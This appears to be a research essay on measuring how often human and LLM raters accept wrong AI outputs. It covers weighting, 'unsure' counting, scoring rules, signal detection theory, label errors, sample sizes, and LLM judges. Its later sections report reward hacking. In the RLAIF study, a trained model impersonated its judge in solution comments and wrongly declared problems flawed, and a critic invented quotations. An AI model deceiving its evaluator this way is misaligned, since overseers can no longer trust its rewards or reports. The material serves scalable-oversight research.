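Two researchers can report different error rates from the same verdicts if they weight the questions differently or differ in how they count "unsure" answers. Readers can't see either choice in the final percentage.

### Weighting the questions

Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions. On 200 of them, the models before and after RLHF were both right or both wrong, with those two groups balanced. On the other 50, only one model was right. Because this was not a random sample, they weighted each verdict in proportion to the number of questions it stood for, so that the results would describe the whole collection.

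An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose both models fail on most questions.

| | Both models right | Both models wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Questions sampled | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Trained model's right outputs | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Trained model's accepted outputs | 90 | 40 | 30 |

A simple count over the 250 questions puts the trained model's correctness at 50% and its approval at 64%. Weighting each group by its true share gives

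correctness = 0.2 × 100% + 0.7 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 25%

approval = 0.2 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 52%

The gap between approval and correctness is therefore 27 percentage points. The simple count gives 14 because the sample contains far too many questions that both models got right.

The study's false positive rate didn't need this correction, because it came only from questions that both models got wrong, and the researchers sampled those at random. But this excludes every question that the initial model got right and the trained model got wrong. If training introduced especially convincing errors on those questions, the rate would not include them.

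Reweighting removes the bias from an uneven sample but can leave a less precise estimate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sorted a model's exam answers into bands by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checking 200 answers. When they drew equal numbers from each band, the weighted estimate of accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When they drew from each band in proportion to its size, the estimate was typically off by 2.46 points. An experimenter who mainly wants the false positive rate may still prefer an uneven sample, because a random one contains few wrong outputs if the model is usually right.

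### What to do with "unsure"

Raters in the RLHF experiment rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted only answers above 50% as acceptance, so 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection. The table shows invented verdicts on 100 wrong outputs before training and 100 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 40 | 45 |
| Unsure | 30 | 10 |
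| Accepted | 30 | 45 |
| False positive rate, "unsure" counted as rejection | 30% | 45% |
| False positive rate, "unsure" left out | 43% | 50% |
| False positive rate, "unsure" counted as acceptance | 60% | 55% |

Depending on the rule, training made raters much worse, slightly worse or slightly better at stopping wrong outputs.

The best way to count "unsure" answers depends on what would happen to a doubtful output in practice. "Unsure" works as a rejection if a developer uses only the outputs that someone has approved, and as an acceptance if the developer uses everything that nobody objects to. Researchers who only want to know how well people can tell two things apart sometimes leave these answers out. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which asked people whether their teammates were human, did this with "Not sure"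 answers. Raters are probably unsure about the hardest cases, so leaving those answers out makes the raters look more accurate than they are.

How "unsure" verdicts are counted affects the results of the control run in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers. Raters often chose "unsure" for that model's QuALITY answers, and each "unsure" on a wrong answer counted as a successful rejection. Part of the control's low false positive rate may therefore come from raters doubting poor explanations rather than detecting errors.

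When raters answer on a scale, the number of errors they are counted as catching depends on the cut-off. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated their agreement with an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. When a score of 2 or lower counted as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But the average score for a planted error was 2.73, so with a slightly higher cut-off, many more errors would probably have counted as caught, with more false alarms.

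One way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is called the area under the curve, or AUC. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The measure uses every level of the scale, so it is only as informative as the raters' reported confidence.

### Paying for honest confidence

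Payment can distort the confidence that raters report. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a right verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, a right verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. "Unsure" always earned $2.

Let q be the rater's honest belief that the verdict they favor is right, so q is at least one half. The expected payments are

certain: 9q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 8q

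75% confident: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

unsure: 2

At q = 0.5, these come to $5, $3 and $2. Claiming certainty pays best even for a rater who is guessing at random, and its advantage grows as q rises. The researchers designed the payments this way to discourage "unsure" answers. Many programmers still chose 75%, so the raters evidently weren't just maximizing their pay.

The pay scheme also affects the false positive rate. A rater with no idea whether a program works could answer "unsure", which counts as a rejection. If the pay leads the rater to guess instead, they will accept about half of the wrong programs they would have marked "unsure".

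A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy: a person earns the most on average by reporting exactly what they believe. The quadratic rule is a common example. With a top payment of $9 and a reported confidence r in the favored verdict, it pays

$9 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the verdict is right, and $9 × (1 − r²) if it is wrong

The table compares the expected payments under both schemes.

| Rater's honest belief | Wen and colleagues: certain / 75% / unsure | Quadratic rule: certain / 75% / unsure |
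|---|---|---|
| 50% | **$5.00** / $3.00 / $2.00 | $4.50 / $6.19 / **$6.75** |
| 75% | **$7.00** / $3.50 / $2.00 | $6.75 / **$7.31** / $6.75 |
| 95% | **$8.60** / $3.90 / $2.00 | **$8.55** / $8.21 / $6.75 |

The quadratic rule rewards honesty but gives raters little reason to work. A rater can earn $6.75 by answering "unsure" without looking at the program. Ten minutes of checking that raises their belief to 75% increases their expected pay by only 56 cents, compared with $2 under the study's scheme. An experimenter could stretch the quadratic rule so that "unsure" pays $2 and a correct verdict given with certainty pays $9, but raters would then have to lose $19 when they were certain and wrong. Few people would accept such a job, so discouraging "unsure" was a reasonable way to encourage effort, though it made the confidence reports less meaningful.

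Michael and colleagues proved that their logarithmic score for debate judges is proper, because the penalty for each round doesn't depend on the probability the judge reports. But the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) suggests that such large losses could make people too afraid to report high confidence.

In one version of their two-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues set the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. Judges who were at least about 70% sure did best to claim complete confidence. A report of complete confidence could therefore mean anything from about 70% to 100% sure, so averaging these reports would overstate the judges' certainty.

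### Sensitivity and leniency

Raters can differ in how much evidence they want before they accept an output. Signal detection theory separates this leniency from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of soundness, which varies but is stronger on average for right outputs. The rater accepts an output if this impression exceeds some threshold.

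*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the two standard measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. With acceptance as the response of interest,

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × (z(TPR) + z(FPR))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The value of c is negative for a lenient rater and positive for a strict one.

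Two hypothetical raters each judge equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. The lenient rater accepts 90% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. The strict rater accepts 50% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error rate, half of outputs right | 30% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Evaluation error rate, 90% of outputs right | 14% | 46% |
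| Evaluation error rate, 10% of outputs right | 46% | 14% |

The two raters have the same error rate and the same ability, but the lenient rater accepts five times as many wrong outputs. Either could cut their error rate on the balanced set to 26% by moving to a neutral threshold, without getting any better at spotting mistakes. A rater who accepts 70% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones also has a 30% error rate on that set, but a lower d′ of 1.05.

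A rise in the false positive rate can mean that raters have become more trusting or that wrong outputs have become harder to recognize. The true positive rate helps distinguish these explanations, because a rater who is only more trusting also accepts more right outputs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nearly all of the extra approval after RLHF went to wrong outputs, while approval of right outputs hardly rose or even fell. This points more to wrong outputs becoming harder to recognize than to raters becoming more trusting.

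By the same formulas, the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study, who accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones, had a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3. Their weak discrimination and their leniency both contributed to the false positives.

People who have already formed an opinion can be too strict instead. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. When an AI system disagreed with their first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. Berger and colleagues likewise conclude that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and use too little of it.

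These calculations assume that the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. A figure calculated from pooled verdicts can differ from the average of the individual raters' figures. The formulas also fail for a rater who accepts every right output, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

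Experimenters can check whether the theory fits their raters. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes such a test on language models that had to recognize AI-written texts and were told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated share should move the threshold but leave sensitivity unchanged. The same test would work with human raters who are told what share of the outputs is wrong.

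### Correcting for a faulty key

Some outputs that the key marks as wrong are really right, for instance because a test was unfair. Let m be their share of the outputs marked wrong. If raters treat them like any other right output, they accept a fraction TPR of them, so

measured FPR = (1 − m) × FPR + m × TPR

If the true false positive rate is 30%, the true positive rate is 80% and m is 10%, the measured false positive rate is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35. The raters seem to accept 35% of wrong outputs, but the extra five points come from errors in the key.

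Faults in the other direction lower the measured true positive rate. If a share n of the outputs marked right are really wrong, then

measured TPR − measured FPR = (1 − m − n) × (TPR − FPR)

With m and n both at 10%, a true difference of 50 points is measured as 40, so the raters look worse at telling right from wrong than they are. Real keys can be this faulty. For the software patches that Shen and colleagues rechecked, m was 13% and n was 10%.

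An experimenter who knows m and n can solve the equations for the true rates. But the correction assumes that a rater's chance of accepting a right or wrong output doesn't depend on whether the key labels it correctly. That assumption fails when the same feature of an output causes errors in both the key and the rater's verdict. For example, a program that breaks only on a rare input may pass the hidden tests and also look sound to a programmer, whose mistake in accepting it then isn't counted. Similarly, hurried raters may misread a story in the same way as the careful readers who supplied the gold label, so their error is counted as a correct verdict.

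In the example with m at 10%, the measured rate could range from 27% if raters rejected every mislabeled output to 37% if they accepted every one. Choi and colleagues make the same independence assumption when they correct an LLM rater's ratings for errors in human labels. They add that if the reliability of the human labels is unknown, one label per output generally isn't enough to recover the true accuracy. The safest remedy is to have experts recheck a random sample of the outputs under each label, then compare the raters' verdicts on the mislabeled outputs with their verdicts on the rest.

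### Repeated verdicts and sample size

An experiment also needs enough verdicts to separate a real difference from chance. For two false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

verdicts per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. Distinguishing a rate of 45% from one of 55% takes about 390 verdicts on wrong outputs in each group. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many.

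By this formula, detecting the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% that Wen and colleagues found with the general reward model requires about 65 verdicts per group. Detecting the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming requires about 107. Their comparisons of roughly 100 questions were therefore large enough to detect these rises, but probably too small to detect a rise of 10 points.

The formula assumes independent verdicts, and verdicts from the same rater are rarely independent, because a trusting person tends to be trusting every time. If each rater gives k verdicts, the number of independent verdicts that the data are worth is roughly

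effective number = total verdicts / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike one rater's verdicts are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different raters) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is only 0.05. Then 390 verdicts from ten raters are worth about 134 independent ones, while 390 verdicts from 39 raters are worth about 269. With ten raters, even an unlimited number of verdicts would be worth no more than 200.

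Using the same raters for both models reduces this problem, because a rater's general leniency affects both sets of verdicts and largely cancels out. Wen and colleagues did this and compared error rates rater by rater, so the ten programmers counted as ten observations rather than hundreds.

Differences between raters may matter most for false positives. Khan and colleagues found that their judges' accuracy varied much more when a lone consultant defended a wrong answer than when the consultant defended a right one. Because some judges happened to see more wrong answers than others, the researchers calculated each judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers and averaged the two.

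Verdicts on the same output can also resemble one another, because some errors fool nearly everyone. The *EduPanel* study collected 960 expert ratings of correct AI assessments, and the experts revised about 160 of them (17%) after seeing the AI's output. All of these revisions fell on about 15 of the 80 items (19%), so treating them as 160 independent observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence. One solution is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups instead of single verdicts, as *Represented but misread* does with groups of texts from the same source. If each rater judges several outputs and each output is judged by several raters, the analysis has to account for both kinds of grouping.

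### When errors are rare

Most testbeds contain many wrong outputs, often about half. Errors are much rarer in ordinary work with a good model, and people may be worse at catching them for that reason alone.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The finding attracted attention because airport screeners and radiologists also look for rare targets.

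People seem to miss rare targets because they need more evidence before reporting one, not because they see less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller.

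A rater's targets are errors, so a rater who is reluctant to report targets accepts more outputs. A neutral rater with a d′ of 1.28 accepts 26% of wrong outputs. If rare errors made that rater as lenient as the one described earlier, the false positive rate would rise to 50% with no loss of ability. A test set in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore make raters look far better at catching errors than they are at work, where errors are rarer.

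How people learn that errors are rare affects the result. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants received feedback after every image. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the effect appeared only with feedback. Raters seldom find out whether each verdict was right, but telling people the rate can be enough to produce the effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students knew what share of the images showed one and received no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

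In that condition, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because voting strengthens whichever answer most people favor, even if it is wrong.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. Images of cancerous cells always made up 20% of those that needed labels, but the researchers varied their share among the images that came with feedback. When that share was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. Practice rounds could affect raters of AI outputs in the same way. If half of the practice outputs are wrong and raters are told the answers, they will probably be more suspicious in the main test than they would be at work.

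It is uncertain how far these results apply to reading a program or a proof. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses in image searches to hasty responses, which people correct if they have the chance. A rater who spends ten minutes on one program is less likely to press the wrong button out of habit.

The direct way to find out is to test raters on sets with a realistic share of errors, but this is expensive. If 5% of outputs are wrong, collecting 390 verdicts on wrong outputs takes 7,800 verdicts per group. Signal detection theory offers a cheaper estimate. An experimenter could measure d′ on a half-wrong set, then measure only the true positive rate on a set with few errors, where right outputs are plentiful. The false positive rate on that second set follows from

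z(FPR) = z(TPR) − d′

With d′ at 1.28 and a true positive rate of 90%, the estimated false positive rate is 50%. This estimate assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but raters who expect few errors may also check less carefully, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when its instructions understated the error rate. The low-error set would therefore still need some wrong outputs to test the estimate.

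## Do results on checkable tasks hold for stronger models and for tasks with no answer key?

Developers depend on human judgment most for work that has no answer key, such as a research plan or advice about a hard decision. None of the studies discussed here compared raters' errors on such work with their errors on tasks that have a key. People probably accept poor work that looks convincing in both cases, but the rates measured on stories, programs and math problems can't show how often they do so when there is no key.

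### From programs and stories to research plans

Results on checkable tasks may hold for tasks with no answer key, because the raters' weaknesses don't seem tied to one kind of task. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers trusted invented statistics, and programmers who couldn't follow the code relied on a few easy tests. Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Someone judging a research plan is just as likely to lack time and knowledge.

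Results on keyed tasks might not hold for tasks with no answer key, because errors in keyed tasks are often local: a program fails on a single input, or one sentence in a story contradicts an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that a scientific proposal may instead hide a causal assumption, and an experiment may hide a confound, a second factor that could explain its result. Suppose a plan would test a tutoring program by comparing the grades of pupils who signed up with those of pupils who didn't. Every sentence in the plan could be true, but motivated pupils are more likely to sign up, and the rater has to think of this without a line in the text to check. A novice might never notice, while an experienced researcher might see it in seconds, so the false positive rate could be higher or lower than for computer programs.

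What counts as an error is also less clear when a task has no answer key. Two good researchers can disagree about whether a plan is worth carrying out, and a rater who sides with one of them hasn't obviously made a mistake. An experimenter could wait for the result and use that as the key, but a sensible plan can fail, so a bad result wouldn't prove that the rater was wrong to approve it.

Some evidence suggests that training can go wrong in the same way without an answer key. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety. A much stronger model stood in for a human expert. Training directly on the stand-in's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. When a weaker model did the grading instead, the stand-in's scores rose by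 at most about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans, then fell within a few hundred training steps. This resembles reward rising while quality falls, but quality here was measured by another model's scores, and no person judged the outputs.

Partial knowledge can sometimes replace a full key. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use experts who can rule an answer out without knowing the right one, as a cardiologist might say that a case has nothing to do with the heart. In the simplest version, each question has K options and an expert rules out one wrong option at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the expert rules out that answer with probability 1/(K − 1). So if m is the share of the model's answers that experts rule out,

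correctness = 1 − (K − 1) × m

With four options and m at 10%, estimated correctness is 70%. At that level, matching the precision of an ordinary answer key takes nearly four times as many expert judgments.

The same labels could measure rater error. If the answers that experts rule out are a random sample of the model's wrong answers, the share that raters accept is an estimate of their false positive rate. But real experts would probably rule out the most obviously wrong options, which would make raters look more accurate than they are. The method also requires a fixed list of options, which a research plan doesn't have.

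### When the model is rarely wrong

Stronger models make fewer errors on older tests, and the remaining errors may not resemble the ones that disappeared. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports that most available benchmarks were either already solved by models or had unreliable labels. Models also tend to stop making the easy errors first. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that LLM raters tended to miss a larger share of the more accurate models' wrong answers.

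Small faults in the answer key also matter more when wrong outputs are rare. The table assumes that the key wrongly fails 1% of right outputs and never passes a wrong one, and that raters accept 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones.

| Correctness | Outputs needed to find 390 wrong ones | Share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 780 | 1% | 30% |
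| 90% | 3,900 | 8% | 34% |
| 98% | 19,500 | 33% | 46% |

In the last row, a third of the outputs marked wrong are actually correct, and raters were right to accept them. The raters' true rates are the same in every row, but an experimenter could easily conclude that the stronger model's errors are more convincing. With a model this accurate, experts need to recheck every output marked wrong, not just a sample.

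To study a strong model's mistakes, an experimenter needs tasks that are hard for that model. A weaker model would make more mistakes, but they may not be the kind a strong model makes.

### Research-level proofs as test material

New mathematics is an obvious source of such tasks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof assistant Lean, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

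Lean code becomes a gold label only after someone has confirmed what it proves. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the manuscript's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the full result. Comparing the statements can also be hard. The Xena blog describes another project, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Someone also has to run the code, which can take a very powerful computer. The blog's author had no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail these checks, but in November nobody had yet done them systematically.

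Finding wrong proofs is harder. The three withdrawn manuscripts share a single error, a wrong sign, so verdicts on all three would mostly test whether raters notice it. Manuscripts can't be assumed wrong just because they lack Lean code. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the published set leaves out most of the model's failures. Unpublished attempts that looked finished but contained an error would be much better test material.

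An experimenter could take a proof that Lean has confirmed and alter a lemma (an intermediate result) to make it false. A Lean proof of the altered lemma's negation would then confirm that it is false. As with inserted bugs, though, the planted error might be easier or harder to find than errors the model makes itself.

Even people who know the subject well can accept a wrong research-level proof. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions written by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company first thought its solution to the second problem was probably correct, then changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a naturally occurring example of the false positives a rater study would need to count.

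The raters could be mathematicians from neighboring fields, who can follow a proof but don't already know whether it works. They shouldn't see the Lean code or news about withdrawals. At four hours per proof, 390 verdicts on wrong proofs would take each group 1,560 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire main study. Even 65 verdicts, enough to detect only a very large difference, would take 260 hours.

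### Can LLM raters replace people?

LLM raters are far cheaper than people, but they are useful substitutes only if they make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared three LLM raters with the students in their math study, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.065 to 0.501, depending on what the raters saw and whether the LLMs reasoned before giving a verdict.

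Raters can agree simply because they are both usually right. Let a and b be the accuracies of two raters. Half of the answers in this study were right. If each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), while chance agreement is one half. This gives

kappa = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's accuracies.

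| Material and LLM setting | LLM accuracy | Student accuracy | Measured kappa | Kappa if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| Answer and explanation, immediate verdict | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| Answer and explanation, reasoning first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.50 |

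In three of the four rows, the LLMs and students agreed about as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The calculation is rough, and the study used only 40 answers. Agreement in the first row is also low partly because the researchers chose the answers so that immediate LLM verdicts would be wrong on about half of them. Still, these figures only weakly support replacing students with LLMs in a study of rater error. A better test would use only wrong answers and measure whether the ones that fool LLMs also fool people.

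LLM judges also responded differently from people when Carro and colleagues showed them debates about little-known technologies. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
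| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the LLMs, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven because most of the LLMs could already answer most of the questions correctly, while about half of the people started with a mistaken general belief.

Carro and colleagues tried to even this out by instructing LLMs to hold the same false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps an assigned belief may just be following its instructions, so this is a poor imitation of a person who is wrong but willing to reconsider.

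### Training against a weak LLM judge

With LLM raters, researchers can measure how a judge loses accuracy during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, using RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI system in place of the human raters. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The share of favorable votes was the reward. In these runs, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

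The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer without gold labels would have seen only the rising reward. The model had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge, and it did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The model also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

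Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that depends on stopping training at that point is of little use.

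The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge.

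The experiment is strong evidence that training can find and exploit the weaknesses of a fixed judge, but it can't show which tricks would work on people. Few people would mistake a line in a solution for their own verdict, but people get tired, run out of time and hold on to earlier opinions in ways that an LLM judge may not. People's false positive rate could be higher or lower than the LLM judge's, and a critic might help them more or less. Kenton and colleagues also caution that persuasive arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones when a task has no objective answer.

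### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied why critics help some LLM judges and not others, without training any models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its solution and there was no critic.

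The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and later replies made no measurable difference.

Success required a critic that was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and a judge that checked the critic's objections. In one successful case, the judge had missed, when working without a critic, that a program accepted some impossible inputs. The critic gave an example with three nodes and a total of 3, although the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program.

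In one failure, the critic correctly reported that a program broke when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, citing a special case for zero that the code didn't contain. In that pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful, an effect that would also be worth measuring in people. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

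Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small labeled sample of the intended task before relying on a critic. For research plans, someone would first have to create those labels. As an intermediate step, the researchers propose math problems graded against a list of specific requirements, because each requirement is a claim a judge can check. Grading only final answers wouldn't be enough, because models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps on olympiad problems from the preceding few months. A critic could therefore find a real flaw in a solution whose final answer matched the key.
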